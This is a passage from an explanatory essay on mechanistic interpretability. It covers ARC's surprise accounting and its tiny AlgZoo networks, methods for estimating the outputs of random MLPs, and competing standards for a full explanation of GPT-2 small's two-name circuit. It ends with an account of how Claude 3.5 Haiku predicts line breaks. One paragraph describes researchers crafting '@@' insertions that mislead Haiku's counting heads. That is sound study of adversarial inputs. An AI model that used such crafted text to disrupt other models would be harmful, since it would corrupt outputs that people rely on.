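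ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of 107.

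The circuit's top and bottom halves also have matching arrangements of NOT gates. Noticing this uses 15 bits and saves only slightly more. But wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together, these patterns make the bottom half the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. The seven pairs of AND and OR gates use another 7 bits. The total is then 23 bits, with no surprise left.

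ARC also uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. Training selects one set of weights from a vast number of possibilities, and the strength of that selection can be expressed in bits. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. Once the total surprise is that low, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

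### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for full understanding. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. This network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution.

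The network reads one number at a time and keeps a state of two neurons:

new state = ReLU(recurrent weights × old state + input weights × next number)

scores for the two positions = output weights × final state

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. There are four recurrent weights, two input weights and four output weights.

A version with ideal weights, which ARC built by hand, never makes a mistake and shows how this can work. After the network has read both numbers, x₀ and x₁, the first neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the second holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

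To explain the trained network, ARC first rescaled its neurons so that the input weights became exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's answers. All the weights then had the same signs as in the ideal version, but the other weights differed from it in size. ARC next asked how much those differences matter.

Think of each pair of inputs as a point on a plane. The network has no constant terms, so the plane divides into wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is:

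difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary from wedge to wedge. The difference should be positive when x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative when x₀ is smaller.

In four of the six wedges, only one neuron is active. Each of these four lies entirely on one side of the diagonal line x₀ = x₁, and the difference has the correct sign throughout. The other two wedges contain the diagonal, and both neurons are active there. The network would make no mistakes if a₀ and a₁ were equal in these two wedges, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The network therefore changes its answer along a line slightly tilted from the diagonal, and all its mistakes fall between the two lines.

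The error rate follows from geometry. Near 45 degrees, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope corresponds to an angle of half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. There are two such slivers, on opposite sides of the origin, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so:

error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and it took only a few operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

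The surprise adds up as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the arrangement of the wedges | 0 |
| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Check that a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2,048 in the two wedges on the diagonal | 22 |
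| Surprise left given the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The first and third steps add nothing to the count because they would work the same way for any weights. The count is rough. In the outer wedges, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one of the recurrent weights, so the 14 checks already settle the next four, and a count without this overlap would be about 36.

ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, which probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in both central wedges. ARC did not measure the selection directly, so this match is a judgment. The predicted error rate is stronger evidence because anyone can check it against the network.

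### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every wedge stops working as networks grow. Every neuron can be active or inactive for each number the network reads, so the number of wedges can grow exponentially with the length of the input. The surprise of checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is an upper limit on how much selection training can involve.

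The next network ARC analyzed has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers found approximate symmetries among the wedges, which let them cover several wedges with one check. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that are about as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure of this than for the smaller one. They also used what they learned to build by hand a version that is 99.99% accurate.

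The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. As of January 2026, ARC did not understand it, despite substantial effort. There were too many wedges to check, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable meaning, much as others do in language models.

They found five. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. If the network reads 1, 3 and 2, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 1 and 3, while neuron 4 takes the values 1, 2 and 0. These values follow directly from the weights, to a good approximation.

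Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do almost the same, but neuron 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. These leave-one-out maximums help with this task because leaving out the largest number in a list makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate, although it needs 22 neurons.

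These descriptions explain several parts of the trained network, but they did not lead to an estimate of its accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions are also approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. Deriving the figure of 95.3% would require knowing how often those errors change the answer. The handmade network shows that leave-one-out maximums are a good method for the task, but not why the trained network fails on 4.7% of lists.

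ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine features like these with symmetries, mostly through an algorithm and not by hand. It publicly challenged others to match sampling on the 432-parameter network and said success on its larger models would be a major breakthrough.

### Attempts since January 2026

One of the readers who took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo* fitted a formula to the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% in some cases. The reader pointed out that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It left out most of the neurons and how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, and it only partly explained how the weights produce the behavior.

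Another reader, Keane, found that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was set to zero, which made its behavior easier to follow. The state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and the output weights convert the spiral's angle into a position. A smaller correction helps the network tell the largest number from the second-largest. Nearly every ablation did serious damage, so no large group of neurons seemed unnecessary.

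Someone asked in a reply whether this account could become a mechanistic estimate, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives. Once those are known, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix for each pair of positions. This is closer to a deduction, but the posted results were properties of those matrices, not an estimate of accuracy.

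None of the recent posts ARC listed in mid-November 2026 announced a solution. The open-source library candle-mi now includes code for applying both of ARC's tests to AlgZoo models, which should make new attempts easier to score.

### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has made more progress with networks that have not been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies networks made only of MLP layers, with weights drawn at random. Given the weights of one such network, the method estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through the network.

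The method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate how the multiplication changes the cumulants.
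3. At each activation function (such as ReLU), approximate the new cumulants with a series, ignoring any above a chosen order.
4. After the last layer, read off the average output.

For a network with n neurons per layer, the error from ignoring cumulants above order K shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

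The method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated the probability that a value in the last layer would exceed 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error under 30% even for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, where that many samples would nearly always have included no cases.

This result is relevant to the problem that made the shorter compact proofs fail. A random network consists entirely of the kind of structureless variation that proofs handle badly. The method handles it well because it calculates what typically happens instead of the worst case. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that related methods are competitive with sampling on other problems, including random logic formulas, but those are also random instances.

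### Why trained weights are harder

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions. The sums stay close to a normal distribution, so ignoring the higher-order cumulants causes little error. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the loss, and the patterns this creates may not show up in the low-order cumulants. ARC doesn't expect the method to work even on a network with one hidden layer where only the weights after that layer are trained. For some choices of those weights, the largest cumulants are high-order ones, which the method would ignore.

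Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the network was no longer random once training had begun. They propose treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but have not yet worked out how.

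The 432-parameter network is a bad case in other ways. It has only 16 neurons, and Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on narrow networks, even random ones. It also uses the same weights ten times in a row, and ARC expects this reuse to make estimation much harder.

ARC plans to start with good estimates for a random network and then update them at each step of training. In 2025, it reported partial progress on the network with one hidden layer, using a record of the structure that builds up during training. In mid-2026, when ARC announced a contest to improve its methods for random networks, it wrote that estimation for trained ones is "challenging, even for tiny models". AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, also describes trained networks as the ultimate goal. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*,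 the final round used random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each and closed on October 17, 2026. The published entries may understate what contestants achieved, because most of the better-scoring ones came without a write-up, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey.

Some researchers doubt that the plan can work for trained models. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) argues that any method for finding explanations has to choose which aspects of a model to use its limited compute on. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, considers this choice extremely hard but necessary for explaining anything interesting. According to a later reply, ARC's newer plan, which uses a separate estimator for each computing budget, no longer seems to need this step. Neither side can point to a test on a trained network of realistic size.

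Language models are a further difficulty because the methods need an exact description of the inputs. The AlgZoo inputs come from a normal distribution, but there is no formula for ordinary text, and Wu and colleagues list such inputs as an open problem. Choosing a narrow capability partly avoids this problem. The two-name prompts come from templates, so one could write down the exact probability of each. Deriving the 99.3% from the weights of GPT-2 small would still be hard.

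*Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), described experiments in which ARC researchers tried to estimate how likely trained transformer language models with one to four layers were to produce outputs too rare to show up in random samples. The methods estimate how often a particular output occurs, without guarantees, and they don't explain how the model performs a task.

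## What standard would make an explanation full

Deducing a model's accuracy from its weights is one test of whether an explanation is full. Researchers have used or proposed several others. An explanation might have to recover a fixed fraction of the model's performance, match the model on every prompt, pass a full causal scrub, or still work when activations predicted from its written descriptions replace the real ones. It might also have to predict behavior on new kinds of prompt, or let someone rebuild the mechanism by hand. Each of these tests has hard cases, and an empty or mistaken explanation can pass most of them.

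### A rule that agrees with the model 99.1% of the time

The rule "always name the indirect object" matches GPT-2 small's answers on 99.1% of 100,000 two-name prompts, all but the 884 where Zhang and colleagues found that the model made an error. Any English speaker could have written this rule without looking inside the model. It includes no heads, layers or intermediate steps, and it would fit any other model that is good at the task.

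The 26-head circuit does worse than the rule by this measure. With mean ablation, its agreement on right answers and errors combined is 98.8%. The larger circuit, with 63 additions, agreed on 98.7% of its own test prompts, where the rule would again have scored 99.1%. Anyone judging explanations by overall agreement would therefore choose the rule over both circuits.

The recovered fraction has the same weakness. Suppose the rule also assigns every prompt a logit difference of 3.56, the model's average. Its recovered fraction would then be 1, compared with 0.87 for the 26 heads, so it would pass however high the pass mark was set. A percentage measures how much of the model's output an explanation reproduces, and someone can reproduce the output without knowing the mechanism.

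### What can hide in the last 5%

Even when two explanations consist of the model's own parts, they can recover the same fraction of its behavior and leave out very different things. Suppose a model's logit for the right name is 4.0 higher than for the wrong one on every prompt (the numbers are invented). One explanation gives a difference of 3.8 on every prompt. Another gives 4.0 on 19 prompts out of 20 and 0 on the twentieth. Both average 3.8, a recovered fraction of 0.95. The first may lack dozens of heads that each have a small effect and never change an answer. The second fails completely on some prompts, where the model must be using something the explanation lacks.

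The two computations missing from the 26-head circuit are an example of the second kind of remainder. They explain mistakes on fewer than 1% of prompts, so researchers could have met a 95% pass mark without looking for them.

The pattern of the unexplained remainder can show whether it is noise or the result of missing parts, but its size can't. If the failures were noise, adding a particular group of missing parts should not correct many of them. The heads that Zhang and colleagues added reproduced far more of the errors than random groups of the same size and structure did.

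How precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Dmitry's Koan, a maxim that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept more error than someone who wants a safety guarantee, and an explanation at maximum precision would include a lot of noise. The paper adds that people must also choose a measure of precision. For the two-name task, that could be the average logit difference, the name chosen or the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens. Anyone who claims that an explanation is full therefore has to state the measure and how much error they allow.

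A strict cutoff also makes some claims hard to check. He and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to show that a set of heads clears a cutoff grows with the inverse square of the distance between the set's true score and the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.90, a set that truly scores 0.91 takes roughly 25 times as many interventions as one that scores 0.95.

### Agreement on every prompt, errors included

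Counting errors separately shows that the naming rule agrees with the model on none of its 884 errors. But agreement on errors has to be read together with agreement on right answers. On the Python documentation task, switching from mean to resample ablation shrank the gap between these two rates for a handmade circuit from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because its agreement on right answers fell from 77% to 47%.

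An explanation can agree with the model on every tested prompt without explaining its errors. If we add to the naming rule a list of the 884 prompts where the model errs, the rule agrees with the model on all 100,000 prompts. But specifying those 884 prompts takes about 7,300 bits, as much as the surprise the list removes, so the list explains nothing under ARC's surprise accounting. The list also doesn't help predict errors on new prompts, so the test needs new prompts or a limit on the explanation's length.

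The test is too strict in another respect. If the model prefers "Mary" by 0.01 logits and an explanation's prediction of that difference is off by 0.02, the predicted name may be wrong even though the explanation describes the model almost perfectly. Checking whether the predicted logit difference is within a set tolerance would be fairer in such cases than counting matching answers.

Even an unlimited number of answers can also fail to reveal how a network is connected inside. He and colleagues describe two tiny, noisy networks that give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input, when read after a fixed delay. The units feed back into each other in one network and form a one-way chain in the other. No experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one inner unit as well can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about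 17 trials.

### Tests of what happens inside

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore separates behavioral faithfulness, which means giving the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. This excludes the naming rule, which has no intermediate values.

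A vague hypothesis can pass a causal scrub, as the one-node account of the bracket model did, and the test can also fail to detect parts that matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because these neurons were about equally active on every question.

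The claim that the 12 neurons don't matter would pass a scrub restricted to these questions, even though the neurons support more than a quarter of the model's preference. Whether a full explanation must include them depends on what it is supposed to explain. They help explain why the preference is so strong, but there is no sign that they help explain why the model picks Paris over Stockholm.

Replacing activations with simulated ones is a stricter test. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, proposes it as a way to check written descriptions of features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that either people or AI systems can make the predictions it needs. The test could work like this:

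1. Describe in words what makes each part of the model active.
2. Give a person or a language model the description and a text, but not the real activations, and ask how active the part is at each word.
3. Put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones.
4. Run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does.

A causal scrub uses only values that the model produced, so researchers can run one without knowing how a head encodes "this name is a repeat" or how strong the signal is. Simulation requires knowing both. The third step, putting the predicted values into the model, is essential because predictions can be accurate but still useless. If a feature is active on one word in 1,000, the description "never active" is right 99.9% of the time. Putting zeros into the model exposes the mistake, because the model then lacks the feature on the words where it matters.

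No one has simulated every part of a language-model circuit in this way, though OpenAI's researchers ran a small version of the test when they fixed the query in the quote circuit at a constant. The essay reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so the field has to use weaker ones. Compounding errors may be part of the reason. If the description of each of 12 layers preserved 90% of the model's performance and the losses multiplied, only 28% would be left.

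A description can also score well in simulation without being a full explanation. It could be a long table of words and activations, or it could be so vague that a capable language model fills the gaps with what it learned about English in training, in which case the score would partly reflect the simulator rather than the explanation.

### Rebuilding, predicting and deducing

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to build a replacement for it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of Cammarata and colleagues, who in 2020 replaced the curve detectors of an image-recognition network with simple handmade ones. They put the replacements back into the original network, which matters because a handmade network that stands alone shows only one possible way to do the task. For example, ARC's ideal version of the 10-parameter network never makes a mistake, so by itself it can't explain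 the trained network's errors.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, a paper on explanation in neuroscience, Craver makes the same point with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. People can multiply by sliding the sticks past each other, but most people don't multiply this way. Craver would call an account of how people multiply that relied on the sticks a "how-possibly" model. A "how-actually" model describes the parts that really produce the result.

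Prediction is closer to what many researchers mean by understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. New kinds of prompt are a good test because no one could have fitted the explanation to them. For example, OpenAI's researchers used their bracket circuit to correctly predict failures on long nested lists.

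But accurate predictions don't require an explanation. Craver points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicts where the planets will appear without explaining why they move, and that the habits of roosters predict the sunrise. Similarly, a second copy of GPT-2 small would predict the first one perfectly on every prompt. In Craver's view, an explanation must also answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For a language model, these can include what would happen if someone ablated a head or reversed a signal. The naming rule doesn't answer these questions. Someone could answer them by running the experiments on the copy, but that wouldn't explain how the model works.

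There is also no natural limit to what counts as a new kind of prompt, and a test on very different prompts may test a different capability. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the possibility that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the data, and enough regions to cover all of it, but no single explanation that holds everywhere. Together, these explanations could predict every case. Whether they counted as one full explanation would depend on their total length and how much they had in common.

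A bound or estimate of the model's accuracy deduced from its weights covers every input in the distribution, so it doesn't depend on a choice of test prompts. But accuracy is a single number, and different mechanisms can be equally accurate. A brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy without any insight, so the standard also has to consider the length of the proof or the amount of computation. An estimate would be more convincing if it also gave the right error rate for smaller groups of prompts, such as those in which someone gives away a bone.

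### How much detail is enough

Taken literally, a full explanation leaves nothing out. Craver places accounts of a mechanism on a scale from sketches to ideally complete descriptions. A sketch has gaps, which are dangerous when hidden by filler terms such as "encode", "inhibit", "process" and "represent". These terms name what a part does without specifying how it does it. They are harmless as reminders of work still to do, but people who forget that they are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding.

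"The late MLPs compare the years" is a filler term of this kind, because Hanna and colleagues could not explain how the MLPs do it. "S-inhibition" was also a filler term until researchers measured what the signal contains.

An ideally complete description includes everything relevant to every aspect of the behavior. Craver thinks that few if any scientific explanations are this complete, and that such an explanation would be too unwieldy for prediction and "utterly unilluminating" to people, who can't track so many details. A trace of every multiplication in GPT-2 small has the same drawback. *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Craver denies being committed to the view that more details are always better.

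The more defensible view is that an explanation gets better when it includes more of the details that make a difference to the thing being explained. Which details make a difference depends on the question. A layer that raises "Mary" and "John" equally is irrelevant to why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but it may be essential to why the model says "Mary" and not "the". Craver stresses that once someone has chosen the question, whether a part makes a difference is a fact about the model, not a matter of taste.

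Leaving out a detail can even make an explanation more informative. "The model drops the repeated name" covers more sentences than "the model drops the repeated name when the object is a snack". But the broader claim is only more informative if it is true, and the errors with "bone" show that the object sometimes matters.

This view makes a full explanation possible in principle, because the explanation doesn't have to include everything. But almost every part of a neural network makes some difference. A lower cutoff for backup heads, for example, would have lengthened the list of heads in the indirect-object circuit. So deciding how much detail is enough still requires choosing a tolerance.

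### Several explanations of one network

A capability may have more than one full explanation. Méloux and colleagues studied a tiny exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three neurons and found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly alone. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places in the network that behaved like each step, even when the values there were changed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

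Some of the circuits may be parallel paths that a complete explanation would mention together. Different readings of a single circuit are a more serious problem because they attribute different steps to the same neurons. There may be so many readings partly because exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, which rule out few of them. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to four. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Language models are much larger and do much more, so these results don't show whether they have more competing explanations or fewer.

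Yavuz found a milder form of the problem in language models. The right answer to one riddle about a character in *The Lion King* is "Scar", but copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", makes Qwen3-1.7B say "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this riddle and others like it. Two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to make the model prefer the other answer in 3 of the 10 riddles on which the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. So a group of neurons can change the answer without being the explanation.

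Larger disagreements also occur. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who studied how a network performs the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. Makou and colleagues list further evidence that a circuit may not identify a unique mechanism, including pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer in parallel.

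Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival explanations by their virtues, which they take from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The virtues include accuracy on the data at hand, success on new data, simplicity, and the ability to account for several findings together. Another is being hard to vary, which they define with a score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Adding an exception for every mistake makes an explanation more accurate but also more complex.

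The naming rule would do well on accuracy and simplicity, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude it before weighing those virtues, because they consider only explanations that refer to real parts of the model and trace a causal chain through them. In their assessment, circuits are accurate and testable but do little to connect one task with another. The framework has two limits as a standard of fullness. Simplicity can mean fewer parts, a shorter description or a shorter program, and the choice can change which explanation ranks higher. The virtues also show only which of two explanations is better, not whether it is good enough.

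*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues against assuming that every network has one true decomposition, since mechanisms exist at several levels and none is more real than the others. This works well for compatible explanations, such as one in terms of heads and another in terms of the neurons and weights inside them. It doesn't help when two explanations at the same level contradict each other.

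Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond to such contradictions. Researchers can be pragmatic and accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. Or they can set stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a candidate.

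He and colleagues suggest making smaller claims. The exact number of heads that carry the answer is unstable. In one model, it went from two to three and back during the second half of training, even though the cutoff was fixed and the model's accuracy was steady. A claim such as "some set of at most three heads is enough" is easier to establish, and researchers can state in advance how often they are willing to be wrong. The team certified 220 of 223 such claims about circuits in seven language models. A full explanation could consist of many such claims, although no list of them guarantees that nothing is missing.

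### Whether anyone could hold a full explanation

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should aim to fully understand neural networks, though it concedes that full understanding has no watertight definition and may be impossible. The essay says researchers don't need a definition yet. AI developers have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of general intelligence because they could measure improvement. Interpretability researchers also have tests, which their methods are far from passing, and they can raise the standard each time a method meets it. The next goal would be an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1.

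One commenter on the essay replied that full human understanding is unattainable. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about an AI system, no one can have it, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and it won't fit in a human head. Looking up only the details relevant to each question wouldn't make a person certain of the answer, because they would also have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the system could change it, which again requires knowing the whole system. The remaining option is to accept good informal arguments instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice, and doubts that such a modest goal still deserves to be called ambitious.

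The first part of this argument is weak when applied to a single narrow capability. The two-name task requires little knowledge of the world, and a person could study an explanation many pages long. The part about hidden structure is stronger, because even a narrow task runs through the whole model, as Zhang and colleagues found when the word "bone" turned out to matter. ARC's approach of assuming no further structure until someone points it out gives up certainty, but scientists don't usually demand certainty before calling something understood.

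People may also be unable to grasp some of the concepts a model uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a concept alien if it matters to the model's behavior but no one could translate it into terms people understand. The paper calls the conjecture that such concepts are absent or unimportant "explanatory optimism". The strong version is that people can understand everything important about how a model behaves, given enough time and good tools, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The paper doesn't argue that either version is true, but it claims that interpretability research can succeed only if at least the weak one is.

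Some evidence suggests that people can understand unfamiliar methods. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to use Fourier transforms to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. No one expected this method, but researchers understood it once they found it. However, this is only one small network, and people already knew about Fourier transforms, so the example doesn't establish the conjecture.

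### Three explanations scored

The most defensible standard combines several of the tests. A full explanation would be much shorter than a trace of the model's calculations, and someone could use it without running the model. It would predict both the model's right answers and its errors on new prompts, to within a stated tolerance. It would also give the model's intermediate values and correctly predict what happens when researchers change them.

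The table compares three of the explanations described earlier. "Not tested" means that the researchers who proposed or re-examined the explanation reported no such test. The indirect-object circuit has the most failures partly because researchers have tested it the most. The quote circuit is easier to follow, but most of its entries are "Not tested". Only the explanation of the 10-parameter network, which isn't a language model, comes close to the combined standard.

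| Standard | Indirect-object circuit (GPT-2 small) | Quote circuit (sparse model) | 10-parameter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recovered fraction | 0.87 at first; 0.96 or 0.64 in a retest, depending on the ablation | Not tested; it reached a target loss of 0.15 | Not tested; the explanation covers all ten weights |
| Agreement on every prompt, errors included | Fails: 99.5% of right answers but 15.2% of errors | Not tested | Not tested directly; the geometry places every error in two thin slivers |
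| Full causal scrub | Fails: keeps 50% of the logit difference, or 22% in a stricter version | Not fully tested; early partial tests went badly | Not tested |
| Simulated activations | Not tested | One part only: a constant query costs 18% of the head's benefit | Not tested |
| New kinds of prompt | Mixed: predicts that repeating "Mary" hurts, but not that the model still usually favors her | Not tested | Not tested directly; the geometry covers every pair of numbers |
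| Rebuilding by hand | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: the handmade version does the task but makes no errors |
| Bound or estimate from the weights | Not tested | Not tested | Passes: gives the observed error rate of about 1 in 13,000 |

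## Whether one full explanation would bear on frontier models

Suppose researchers fully explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary", by the combined standard above. They would have shown that people can fully explain at least one capability of one ordinary language model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are far larger and do far more. To draw a conclusion about them, one needs four further premises:

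1. Researchers did not pick the capability because it was easy to explain.
2. The cost of the method grows slowly enough with the size of the model.
3. The mechanisms in one model recur in others.
4. What matters for safety is the kind of thing that an explanation of a capability covers.

The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. As an illustration, if each claim independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 24% chance that all four were. Some of the best evidence on these claims comes from a close study of a single capability in a commercial model.

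### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only a list of tokens that don't show how many characters they contain. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They tried widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

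In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and period. Haiku predicts a line break. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it works roughly like this:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line has. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones, which gives a rough count of tokens. In effect, the head multiplies that count by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter.
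2. Similar heads measure the width of earlier lines and store it at the line breaks.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. Haiku represents each number as a position along a twisting curve. A boundary head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head then attends to the line break most strongly when the line is almost full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Haiku combines several with different offsets.
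4. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. The vectors for these two numbers are nearly at right angles, so a simple flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

The researchers tested the steps by intervening in the model. When they replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with the average representation of another count, Haiku's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count harmed predictions much more where the next token was a line break than elsewhere. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others.

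The researchers also used their account to design text that would mislead Haiku. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in records of changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text, these heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code.

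This account is detailed but is not a full explanation. Gurnee and colleagues tested its steps separately, and they did not study how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word is several tokens long. On real text, the flat boundary in step 4 scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because Haiku's prediction of the next word is sometimes wrong.

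### Capabilities chosen because they are clear

Gurnee and colleagues advise others to study tasks that models do consistently well and that appear often in training. One defense of this advice is that it helps avoid cherry-picking. Michaud and colleagues had earlier used an automatic method to group a 70-million-parameter model's predictions by the skill they seemed to require, and line-breaking was among the 400 largest groups, so it was not a puzzle invented for a study. Common skills like this account for much of what a model does, so their mechanisms may be more typical than those behind a task chosen because it interests people.

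But Gurnee and colleagues recommend such tasks mainly because they are likely to have clearer mechanisms, in other words, because they are easier to explain. Other researchers have done the same. Wang and colleagues chose the two-name task partly because a short procedure solves it, and OpenAI's team picked three circuits that looked simple.

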